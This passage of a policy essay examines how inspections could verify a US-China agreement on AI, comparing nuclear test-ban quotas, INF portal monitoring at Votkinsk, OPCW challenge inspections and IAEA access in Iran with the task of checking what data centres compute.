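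Coe and Vaynman, however, argue that domestic politics obstructs arms control because a severe trade-off leads each side to refuse the inspections that the other side's hawks demand. If so, political will depends partly on how much inspectors would see, and leaders can't simply supply more of it. The IPG commentary's analogy with missiles is also imperfect, because a missile that inspectors never see is still of a roughly known kind, whereas an AI model that a state chose not to submit might be the most dangerous one it had.

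Leaders sometimes change their minds for reasons that have little to do with technology. Vaynman's 2026 book, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, finds that leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible by creating uncertainty about what an adversary will do. A state that refuses inspectors now may therefore accept them after a change of government.

### National safety rules in parallel

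States that won't admit inspectors need arrangements that work without them. Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules on how a state behaves, which others can observe through the effects, rather than limits on what it may build. The drawback, which they acknowledge, is that nobody can respond until the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but much less so for an AI system that its makers can no longer control.

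Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) proposes a plan that would start earlier, called "AI safety in parallel". Each government would regulate its own developers because it saw this as good for its own security, whatever the other did. The two would still talk, to help each other make AI safer and to keep track of roughly what the other was doing. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now.

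American researchers have more experience of testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Chinese regulators have spent four years building a system of compulsory registration and testing. Each country could learn from the other, but a method for testing a dangerous ability may also help someone to create it. Sheehan's rule is to share techniques that improve safety far more than capability. For example, he would want even an adversary to adopt a change that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. The rule is sensible, but no accepted measure of safety yields percentages like these, so officials would have to rely on judgement.

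The plan avoids the trade-off between reassurance and exposure because neither state promises anything that the other needs to verify. For the same reason, it works best against dangers that a government would want to reduce even if its rival did nothing, such as an accident in its own laboratories. It does less about racing, where a government may cut corners because it fears that its rival is doing so. Sheehan hopes that talks will ease this fear. Officials can't take each other's word, but over many meetings they can judge whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. This is only weak evidence of how the other side will act, since an official may understand a danger and still lose the argument at home. Sheehan accepts that the approach may prove insufficient and that governments would then have to adapt quickly.

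### An exchange of practices without a treaty

Following Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that technical experts from government agencies in both countries meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks. The talks would first cover cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander reject a suggestion by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, that the talks should aim for modest limits on both countries' AI. They also think agreement on red lines should wait until the exchange has built some trust.

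Their caution comes partly from a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to combine senior officials with specialists. They also want the negotiations to exclude American export controls on chips, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure on China to restrict its open models, which anyone can download and modify.

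These exclusions make the talks easier to hold but limit what they can achieve. Users can remove a model's safeguards once they download it, and MacCarthy and Schonander themselves call the security of open models an unsolved problem. Experts at the talks could discuss technical remedies, but the United States would not press China to withhold a dangerous model.

The talks that the two governments announced in September 2026 are closer to this plan than to arms control. Lonergan notes that the dialogue and the planned channel for reporting incidents include no means of verification or enforcement, and classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. Such measures can help a government find out whether an alarming event was an accident, but they would not reveal a secret training run.

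### Intelligence and the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state which tries to gain sole control of superintelligent AI should expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centres. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could discover the project through espionage, so the threat does not depend on the host admitting inspectors.

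This approach depends on good intelligence. Coe and Vaynman's condition for a deal without inspectors also applies here, so a state's own monitoring must be good enough to make secret cheating unattractive. Intelligence services might miss the smaller clusters, as Scher and colleagues concede. Finding a cluster is also easier than learning what it is used for. A service that knew the location of every large cluster might still be unable to tell which was training a dangerous model and which was answering customers' questions.

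Under a policy of sabotage, a false alarm could lead to an attack on a country that had done nothing wrong. In 2002, American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded, almost entirely from presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. The lack of direct evidence did not surprise them because Iraq had hidden its earlier programmes so well. False alarms also affect deals. Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that monitoring never raises one, but they note that deals become harder to sustain as false alarms grow more likely.

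The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect, because sabotage has a deadline. A nuclear power can deter an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, provided its weapons would survive. Sabotage has to succeed before the developer finishes the model. Once the model is finished, the developer can copy it to other sites, and losing one data centre will matter much less. A government that feared acting too late would be tempted to strike early, on weaker evidence.

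Inspectors could reduce the danger by showing which data centres were harmless. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines inspection with the threat of force, but that threat makes inspectors harder to accept, because their findings, like the treaty's register of chips, would help a rival choose targets.

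## Rivals inspecting each other, from the test-ban talks to New START

The Soviet Union kept foreign inspectors out for forty years after the Second World War, but it had proposed international inspection in March 1928. Its draft disarmament treaty would have let inspectors visit any state suspected on good grounds of cheating and put permanent monitors in arms factories. Most Western governments rejected the draft a year later, and the United States had told its delegates that it would not tolerate inspection by foreigners. This history comes from *Verification* (Kokeyev and Androsov, 1990), written by officials of the Soviet Foreign Ministry, who may flatter Moscow's early record. Still, by the 1950s the United States was asking for inspection and the Soviet Union was refusing it, which makes it hard to attribute either country's refusal to national character.

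### Inspection as espionage

In the 1950s the Soviet Union was far behind the United States in nuclear weapons, and its leaders thought inspectors would make the gap more dangerous. They rejected President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that each country let the other photograph it from the air. They feared that the pictures would help the Americans aim, and that the United States, with so many more bombs, might then destroy the whole Soviet force in one strike. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the Soviet Union could safely allow almost no access.

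The two sides also disagreed about whether inspection or disarmament should come first. Washington wanted inspectors at work before anyone gave up weapons, while Moscow feared that early inspectors would gather intelligence and no disarmament would follow. In 1959 Khrushchev proposed complete disarmament within four years, with unlimited inspection at the end, when states that had complied would have no military secrets left to protect. But a state that had hidden some weapons would then be the only one still armed, so the promise of later inspection did little to reassure Washington.

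### Three inspections or seven

Talks on banning nuclear tests began in Geneva in October 1958, and the dispute over inspection became one about how many visits to allow. As Daley explains in War on the Rocks, seismology could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In July 1960 the Soviet Union offered three visits a year to each country, while the United States and Britain wanted 20. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

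Around the end of 1962 the Soviet Union offered two or three inspections. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported at the time that the United States then lowered its demand from between 10 and 12 to 10, and then to seven, within a few weeks. The two sides also disagreed about automatic seismic stations. The Soviet Union would accept three on its territory, while the Western powers wanted seven, with international inspectors allowed to visit each one eight times a year.

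A U.S. government document from Eisenhower's presidency required any quota to rest on scientific facts and rejected one based on "a purely political decision". A drop of almost half in a few weeks looks more like bargaining than science, although the offer of automatic stations may have justified part of it. Kennedy administration officials could not agree on how many visits they needed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Daley treats both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt each government should tolerate.

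A simple calculation shows what was at stake. Suppose that instruments record 100 ambiguous tremors in a year, that ten of them are secret tests, and that a visit always reveals a test. Three visits chosen at random would catch at least one test with probability

1 − (90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 27%.

Seven visits would raise the chance of catching a test to 53%. But if better instruments cut the number of ambiguous tremors to 30, including the ten tests, three visits would have a 72% chance. Under these assumptions, improving the seismology would have helped detection more than raising the quota from three visits to seven.

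There may also have been a misunderstanding. In April 1963 the State Department told its Moscow embassy to say, if the matter came up, that the United States had never meant to suggest it would accept only two to four inspections. The instruction, described in notes to the department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, suggests that officials expected the Soviets to think otherwise. If Khrushchev did believe that three would be enough, a demand for seven would have looked to him like bad faith.

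In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer to allow inspections. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, the American and British negotiators, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, replied that they would accept a ban in three environments without inspection. The resulting treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect for itself. It left underground tests legal, provided their debris stayed within the testing country's borders. If talks on AI failed over inspectors in the same way, the likely result would be an agreement covering only what satellites and spies can detect, such as the construction of very large data centres, and not what the chips inside were computing.

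### What had changed by 1986

Kokeyev and Androsov think the military balance explains most of the early refusals. Once the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States, around 1970, revealing information about its forces was less dangerous. They concede that refusing inspectors after that was an anachronism and made other governments doubt Soviet sincerity. Parity did lead to some progress. A 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, which had not entered into force when they wrote, gave each side access to the other's blast sites. In test-ban talks between 1977 and 1980, the Soviet Union accepted that a state could request an inspection, but the host could refuse if it gave reasons.

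The first inspections that Moscow could not refuse came from talks about troop manoeuvres. Thirty-five states met in Stockholm from January 1984 to agree on measures to reduce the fear of surprise attack in Europe. Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War* shows that these were the only East-West arms talks to survive the Soviet walkouts of late 1983. NATO wanted states to give advance notice of large exercises and allow inspections to check that notice. The Soviet bloc preferred declarations, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

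Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, but the concessions took another eighteen months. *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (Hotta, 2021) attributes the decision on inspection to Gorbachev, his new foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze, and the Soviet negotiator in Stockholm. Shevardnadze had no diplomatic experience and gave his negotiators more freedom than his predecessor had. The three overcame resistance from the KGB and the military. Hotta finds that the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 was not decisive, though it might seem to explain why Soviet attitudes to secrecy changed.

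Soviet officers had been changing their minds too. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, describe General Staff studies from 1968 and 1972 which found that Warsaw Pact armies could not advance across a Europe already hit by nuclear weapons. This stayed out of stated policy because Party doctrine required victory. Gorbachev thought the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy. In January 1986 his ally Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary that Gorbachev had recognised that nobody would attack the country even if it disarmed completely. A leader who believed that had much less to fear from foreigners photographing his bases than Khrushchev had in 1955. In September 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, went to Stockholm to accept inspection from the air, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

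Parity therefore looks necessary but not sufficient for rivals to accept inspection. It removed the best reason for refusing, but the refusal continued for about fifteen more years, until a leader was willing to overrule the institutions that defended it.

### The Stockholm terms

The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) required states to give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection. It had to give its reasons, but a dispute about them could not delay the visit. The host had to reply within 24 hours and admit the team within 36 hours of the request. Up to four inspectors, accompanied by host-state officials, could then inspect the area from the ground or the air for 48 hours.

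In return, no state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. The Soviet ambassador, Oleg Grinevsky, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK On-Site Checks in Breakthrough at Talks*, "Until the quota has been used up, we would have to accept them." The host could also keep inspectors out of military installations, ships, vehicles and aircraft, as long as it did not use these exceptions to hide an exercise.

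Khrushchev had offered the same number, three. Three inspections were enough in Stockholm partly because much less depended on them. Tens of thousands of soldiers in open country are hard to hide, and an undetected exercise would not have given anyone a new weapon. Lundin regards the inspections as a breakthrough in principle more than a defence against surprise attack, and recalls that the armed forces of several countries, not only the Soviet Union, had strongly resisted them.

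### Watching the gate at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty, signed in December 1987 and in force from June 1988, went much further because it banned a whole class of missiles. Inspectors made baseline visits to check each side's declaration of what it held and where. They watched the missiles being destroyed, made close-out visits to confirm that sites had ended their banned activity, and could return at short notice within a yearly quota. American inspectors carried out 452 inspections of these four kinds, according to an official tally hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. American officials escorted 270 foreign teams over the same period.

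These visits could not establish which missiles were leaving the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow. The plant had assembled the banned SS-20, and the Soviet Union planned to keep assembling the permitted SS-25 there. According to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official American history, the two missiles had similar first stages, travelled in canisters of similar size and weight, and left the plant in similar railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages were 2.87 and 3.07 metres long respectively. An inspector outside the railcar could not be sure which missile was inside.

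The solution was portal monitoring, a continuous check of everything that leaves a site through its gates. Up to 30 American inspectors could live beside the plant for as long as 13 years, patrol its perimeter and examine any railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile. Soviet negotiators proposed letting them weigh, measure and scan the cars. The inspectors could never enter the plant, but eight times a year they could choose a canister and have it opened. These openings made it risky to hide an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister, even when the scanner was not working.

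The United States had no missile that raised the same difficulty, but for reciprocity it opened a plant in Magna, Utah, to Soviet inspectors. Hercules had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile there until 1987, and 400 to 500 vehicles still passed through the plant each week. According to FAS, the inspectors checked every departing vehicle and measured the cargo of the largest with a tape and a fixed rod. American escorts were always present.

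Portal monitoring was to end early if, after the treaty's second year, the Soviet Union went twelve months without assembling the similar missile. Negotiators had tied the treaty's most intrusive inspection to the resemblance that made it necessary. The same reasoning would support close monitoring of AI clusters that can run both permitted and forbidden training, but there the resemblance would not go away, because the same chips can do both kinds of training.

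The United States raised concerns about Russian violations of the INF Treaty from at least 2013 and left the treaty in 2019, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. The treaty's portal monitoring was limited to 13 years and ended in 2001, so the later dispute is poor evidence of whether the inspectors did their job.

### The dispute over X-rays

The scanner, an X-ray machine called CargoScan, measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage inside its closed railcar. The Americans considered it essential, but the Soviets had to approve its technical documents and operating procedures, and their engineers had to finish the building. In December 1989 the two governments signed a memorandum that set detailed rules for equipment and inspections. American experts declared the machine ready the following month.

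In late February 1990, Soviet officials objected to the scanner's tape storage, operating procedures and radiation safety. FAS describes what followed. On 1 March a missile car came out, and the Soviets would not let it enter the scanner. Both sides agreed to keep it in a building inside the American compound, under constant American watch, while their governments discussed what to do. On 9 March the Soviets moved the car out without a scan. The American commander protested and demanded that they open the canister, and they did. Two more cars left unscanned the same day.

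US Secretary of State James Baker complained to Shevardnadze, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks, the Americans accepted changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the treaty allowed the scanner to do. The scanner was in use by the end of March.

The two governments settled partly because other arms treaties were at stake. They expected to sign treaties on strategic and conventional arms that year, and American officials feared that critics would use the episode against the treaties, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). Neither government could gain enough from a few unscanned railcars to justify losing them. The canister-opening rule also gave the Americans another way to check a suspicious missile while they argued about the scanner.

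### From START to New START

The START treaty on long-range missiles extended the American mission at Votkinsk beyond its original 13 years, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. Under New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, the two rivals' own officials continued to inspect each other. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that bilateral treaties use inspectors from the parties 95% of the time. International inspectorates are more common in multilateral treaties.

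New START inspections broke down over reciprocity. Russia suspended them in August 2022, complaining that the United States demanded access to Russian sites while denying Russian inspectors access to American ones, as the former weapons inspector Ritter (2022) reported. Whether or not the complaint was justified, it shows how equal rights on paper can seem unequal in practice, since inspectors also need visas, flights and a host willing to receive them. The treaty expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

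### The same terms at a data centre

Magna is the closest of these precedents to a commercial data centre. A private company kept a working plant running for years with a rival's inspectors at the gate. But the United States chose a plant where little needed to be kept secret from the inspectors, and they never went inside. If American and Chinese inspectors had equal access to each other's largest clusters, the country with the better training methods would still have more to lose, because its rival could learn more from each visit.

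The Stockholm quota might transfer better. Three inspections a year that the host could not refuse might deter more than the 20 that the United States or China could block under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The quota would also limit how much a rival learned and how often it could disrupt the host's work. But the value of a small quota would depend on the information used to choose the sites. By the same arithmetic as in the test-ban talks, three random visits to 100 suspected sites would find a single hidden cluster 3% of the time, or 30% of the time if intelligence had narrowed the list to ten.

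Naming sites in advance works for large data centres as it did for missile plants, because neither is easy to move. Portal monitoring is harder to apply to data centres. A missile had to leave Votkinsk through the gate, and it was so big that it could only be disguised as another missile. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could count chips going in and out, but operators can send a finished AI model out over a cable or use it on site. The nearest equivalent to the railcar scanner would be a network tap, but it would miss undeclared sites, just as the inspectors at Votkinsk would have missed an undeclared missile plant.

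Hosts can protect secrets by limiting where inspectors go, for example by escorting them along an agreed route. At Votkinsk, the Americans had about 2.5 acres to live in and had to ask a day ahead to leave it. The Stockholm rules let hosts close off sensitive places altogether, which hardly hindered the inspectors because the soldiers they had come to see were outdoors. Restricting movement is less useful at a data centre, because the machines whose work inspectors need to check also hold the secrets. An escort can keep inspectors out of other rooms but does little to protect the training code if they have to read it.

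Agreeing on equipment would probably take longest. CargoScan only had to measure the length and diameter of a missile stage, yet it did not come into use until 21 months after the inspectors arrived. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given AI ability would fall almost sevenfold in that time. A threshold that was strict when the two sides signed could become lax before the instrument was working. Total computation is also harder to measure than the fixed dimensions of a missile stage, because the instrument would have to record continuously and a gap in the record could hide part of a training run.

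The INF Treaty had a Special Verification Commission, in which both sides could settle technical questions and revise the procedures. It began work in Geneva in June 1988 and helped produce the 1989 memorandum. Resolving the CargoScan dispute still took a foreign minister's protest, and a railcar sat in a shed for eight days while officials argued. If a training run continued during a dispute of that length, the cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier would perform about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly three times the European threshold. An AI agreement would therefore need a rule for what happens to the machines during a dispute. The power-off rule proposed by Scher and colleagues would work, but it would also let a rival halt an expensive cluster by raising an objection, so the agreement's commission would have to settle in days the kind of question that often took the INF commission months.

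## Inspectors from international bodies and mixed teams

Under the INF Treaty and New START, inspectors at a country's missile sites worked for its main rival. Inspectors from an international body should be less threatening because the body has no army, and states admit such inspectors to more than 1,300 nuclear facilities. But as of 2021, no state had used the strongest inspection right in the Chemical Weapons Convention. As of late 2026, Iran is keeping nuclear inspectors away from its bombed sites, alleging that their findings would help the United States.

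### Who does the inspecting

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined treaties from 1959 to 2015. Institutions supply the inspectors in 47.4% of multilateral cases but only 4.9% of bilateral ones, where the parties almost always inspect each other.

Much of this difference may come from the number of parties. Two countries need only two inspectorates, but if each of the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention inspected all the others, there would be 37,056 inspecting relationships. The figures therefore don't show that states find neutral inspectors less alarming. They also leave out talks that collapsed over inspection, since those produced no treaty to count. On this record, an AI agreement between only the United States and China would probably use American and Chinese inspectors, and would need an international body only once other countries that host chips joined.

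A second pattern in the data is a problem for a neutral body. All ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means (a state's own satellites and sensors) and all seven bans on concealment are in bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a multilateral AI treaty should also protect this kind of monitoring, which would be new.

### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

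The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention with about 100 inspectors. They routinely visit sites that states have declared. A member state can also demand a challenge inspection of any other site it suspects, and the host has no right to refuse.

The accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and its 41-member Executive Council at the same time. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31, vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, according to the treaty article reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, so if both sit on the Council, the inspection goes ahead if nine of the other 39 members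 decline to block it. Under the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could stop an inspection alone.

*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the detailed timetable. For a site the host has not declared, the latest permitted times are as follows.

| Hours after the team lands | What must have happened |
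|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The Director-General has told the host which site the team will inspect |
| 12 | The host has begun recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 | The host has accepted the requested boundary or proposed a wider one |
| 36 | The host has brought the team to the boundary, where it can watch the exits and take samples |
| 108 | The host has let the team inside, even if the two sides never agreed on the boundary |
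| 192 | The team has finished, since an inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the host extends it |

A host that used all the time allowed could therefore keep inspectors outside for five days after learning which site they wanted to see. A chemical plant's soil and waste water may still hold traces of what the plant made. But a data centre's operator could immediately stop a forbidden training run and start a permitted one on the same chips.

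The rules on exits also fit chemicals better than software. Inspectors may examine goods vehicles leaving the site, but they may not search people or private cars. An employee could therefore carry out a copy of an AI model on a storage drive, whereas a useful stock of nerve agent would be too bulky to carry in a pocket. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow searches of people as well as vehicles.

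### What the host may hide

Once inside, the team works under managed access. The host must allow as much access as it can, but it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off displays, and it can limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. In a large complex, it can ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random and see only those. In exceptional cases, it can let only one inspector into a room.

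If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden object is unrelated to the accusation. It might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look in from a doorway. The inspectors must begin with the least intrusive method they think acceptable, and must not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

Two of these techniques would work in a data centre. Inspectors could pick racks at random, and they could use a test that shows only whether a computation stayed under a compute threshold. Covering equipment and logging off computers would not work, because both would hide the machines that the inspectors had come to check.

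British officials tested managed access at their own government's sensitive sites. John Walker of the Foreign and Commonwealth Office concluded from the trials that a host that prepares carefully can offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive (Tucker, 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Hosts who seemed too helpful made the inspectors suspicious. The trials are encouraging because the British government has many secrets to protect, but the inspectors were not looking for a real violation and the hosts had little reason to fear them.

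Tucker also points out that trials in several countries used teams of about ten, while a large site might need many more. He and other specialists worked through an invented case in which 30 inspectors had to reach a 700-acre chemical complex. The two airlines serving the country each had ten free seats a day, so the inspectors could not all arrive on the same day. An AI inspectorate would need aircraft on call to meet its short deadlines.

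### Why nobody has asked for one

Trapp and Tang (2021), in *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*, found that no state had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Both men helped negotiate the treaty and then worked for the OPCW. They suggest that governments hold back because a request openly accuses another state of breaking the treaty, and some governments call it a measure of last resort. A request may also lead to votes in an organisation that prefers consensus, and perhaps to sanctions.

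Tucker adds two reasons for not requesting an inspection that would apply strongly to AI. The accused state may retaliate by demanding an inspection of its accuser, and the accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site. When Tucker wrote, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations but had never requested an inspection. If American intelligence learned of a hidden Chinese cluster from an informant, a request naming the building might expose the informant.

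Governments have looked for less confrontational procedures instead. After the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, which Britain blamed on Russia, Britain asked the OPCW to confirm the identity of the nerve agent rather than use the convention's procedures for challenging Russia. When reports of chemical attacks in Syria multiplied in 2014, the Director-General negotiated special missions with the Syrian government. One investigated whether attackers had used chemical weapons, and another examined gaps in Syria's declaration of its stocks. The missions made some progress at first, but Trapp and Tang report that by 2021 the number of gaps had not fallen.

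Syria also shows that neutral findings don't settle disputes between great powers. Russia questioned whether the investigation there was scientifically sound, although Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect a neutral secretariat's findings to be harder to dismiss as politically motivated. The mission could not name those responsible, so in 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a joint UN-OPCW body to identify them. Two years later Russia vetoed an extension of its mandate, and the body closed. In June 2018 the convention's members gave the task to the OPCW's own staff, which bypassed the veto but deepened the dispute. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes a polarised organisation and a growing controversy over whether its staff should assign blame.

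The right to a challenge inspection may still have deterred violations that nobody knows about. But it has depended on one government being willing to accuse another in public, and a trading partner of China or the United States would have a lot to lose by doing that.

### The nuclear inspectors and Iran

The IAEA relies mainly on routine inspections, which do not imply that a state is suspected of wrongdoing. A state reports the amount and location of its nuclear material and the design of its plants, and inspectors visit to check those reports. This procedure can show that declared material is still in place, but it is poor at detecting plants the state has not declared. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that states can choose to accept, therefore gives the agency more information and access to places beyond the declared plants.

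The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection powers took time to build. Its early rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model inspection agreement came thirteen years after its founding, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count about 3,000 verification activities a year now, a little over two per facility. At that rate, an operator of an AI data centre could fit a 90-day training run between visits. The agency uses cameras and seals to monitor facilities between inspections, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that institutions use remote monitoring at eight or nine times the rate of inspectors from rival states.

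In Iran, the agency lost much of its knowledge within days. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but Israeli attacks, which the United States later joined, prevented them. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. The agency's last estimate of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025. If enriched further, that stock could supply material for as many as ten weapons.

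The agency has since regained very little access. The Hürriyet Daily News article *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but no other facility. That month, the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years. By then, a second war that began in February 2026 had brought new strikes on nuclear sites.

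On 13 November the agency proposed a gradual return. Two days later Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), he added that the agency probably wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked.

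His suspicion would make sense even if the inspectors were not spies, because an honest report on what had survived the bombing would go to the agency's member states, including the United States. A neutral inspector protects the host's secrets only if the inspector's organisation withholds some of its findings from the host's enemies.

The agency could still observe the damaged plants from outside, and its head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that it had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild them. But on 18 November he said that it had been unable to track Iran's uranium stocks for about 18 months and could not confirm that the programme was peaceful (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*, 2026). An AI inspectorate shut out in the same way might see a new data centre being built but know nothing about the work inside existing ones.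 In 18 months, the earlier example cluster of 100,000 chips could perform about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP, six times as much as in its 90-day run. Nuclear inspectors who returned and found all the uranium would have some reassurance, but AI inspectors who returned and found every chip would still not know what the chips had computed in those 18 months.

### What Iraq did to trust

Iraq had better grounds than Iran for suspecting neutral inspectors. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council tasked a UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, with disarming Iraq. If the CIA used UNSCOM's visits to work with plotters, as Coe and Vaynman report, Iraq could not tell an honest visit from a hostile one and had a reason to obstruct both.

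UNSCOM benefited somewhat from its ties with governments. *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* (2021) praises its investigative work and says it occasionally had good intelligence, but finds that it could never guarantee that Iraq had met the UN's demands. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission in late 1999.

An AI inspectorate would face the same temptation. It would need tips to find hidden clusters, and the American and Chinese intelligence services would be the most likely to have them. Each service would also want to know what the inspectors found. The chemical weapons treaty guards against this by forbidding OPCW staff to seek or take instructions from any government, and by barring nationals of the accusing and accused states from challenge inspection teams. These rules make misuse harder, but a government could still secretly recruit an inspector.

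### Mixed teams

The chemical weapons treaty also lets the accusing state send an observer, who can be one of its own nationals, so that someone it trusts can watch the neutral team work. The observer accompanies the team, sees what the host allows, makes recommendations and can talk to the accuser's embassy throughout. The host can refuse the observer, but the final report must record the refusal.

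Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency called ABACC. The inspectors at each plant come from the neighbour that most wants to know whether the country is complying, but they work for ABACC under common rules. The IAEA also inspects in both countries, which gives outsiders a reason to believe the results.

ABACC is a good organisational model for an AI agreement, but a weak precedent for getting rival states to accept inspections, because neither Brazil nor Argentina had nuclear weapons for the inspectors to expose. An American inspector working for a joint agency with China could still go home and describe what they saw in a Chinese data centre. Joint ownership would mainly help the two sides agree on procedures and write one set of findings.

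| | Rival inspectors | Neutral inspectors | Mixed teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Each side tends to grant only what it would accept at home | Can be very wide on paper | Depends on what both sides will grant |
| Expertise | Governments can send their best specialists | Limited by the salaries the body can pay | Each side can add its own specialists |
| Leakage | Straight to the rival | Through reports, recruited staff or shared intelligence | Straight to the rival, unless its nationals only observe |
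| Credibility | High with the inspectors' own government, lower elsewhere | Can reach many states, but powerful ones may reject the findings | High with both sides if they agree on the findings |
| Vetoes | The host can stop cooperating | Depends on the voting rules | Either side may be able to block a finding |

The entries on leakage and credibility show a trade-off. An inspectorate that hands over everything it finds, as Scher and colleagues' draft requires, protects the host's secrets little better than a rival's inspectors would. But both governments must trust officials they did not choose if the inspectorate hands over only a verdict.

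A neutral team with an observer from the other side looks like the best compromise for a data centre. The observer could confirm, without reading the code or the measurements, that the inspectors had tested the right machines and followed the agreed method. A host that refused would face minor diplomatic consequences. The arrangement would be easier to accept than a full team of rivals, though it depends on a test that gives a clear answer without showing the underlying data.

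### Proposals for an AI inspectorate

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation structured like the OPCW. It would mostly monitor remotely, using data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, along with voluntary company reports. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and others when the data looked unusual or a state requested an inspection.

Their most original suggestion is that an unexplained pattern of computing should trigger a challenge inspection automatically. They argue that states fail to request these inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. With an automatic trigger, no government would have to make an accusation or reveal an informant. However, much of the data would come from the suspected state, which could try to keep its figures just below the threshold. The members would also have to agree beforehand on what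 counted as unexplained, and a trigger sensitive enough to catch a careful violator would also lead to inspections of many innocent sites.

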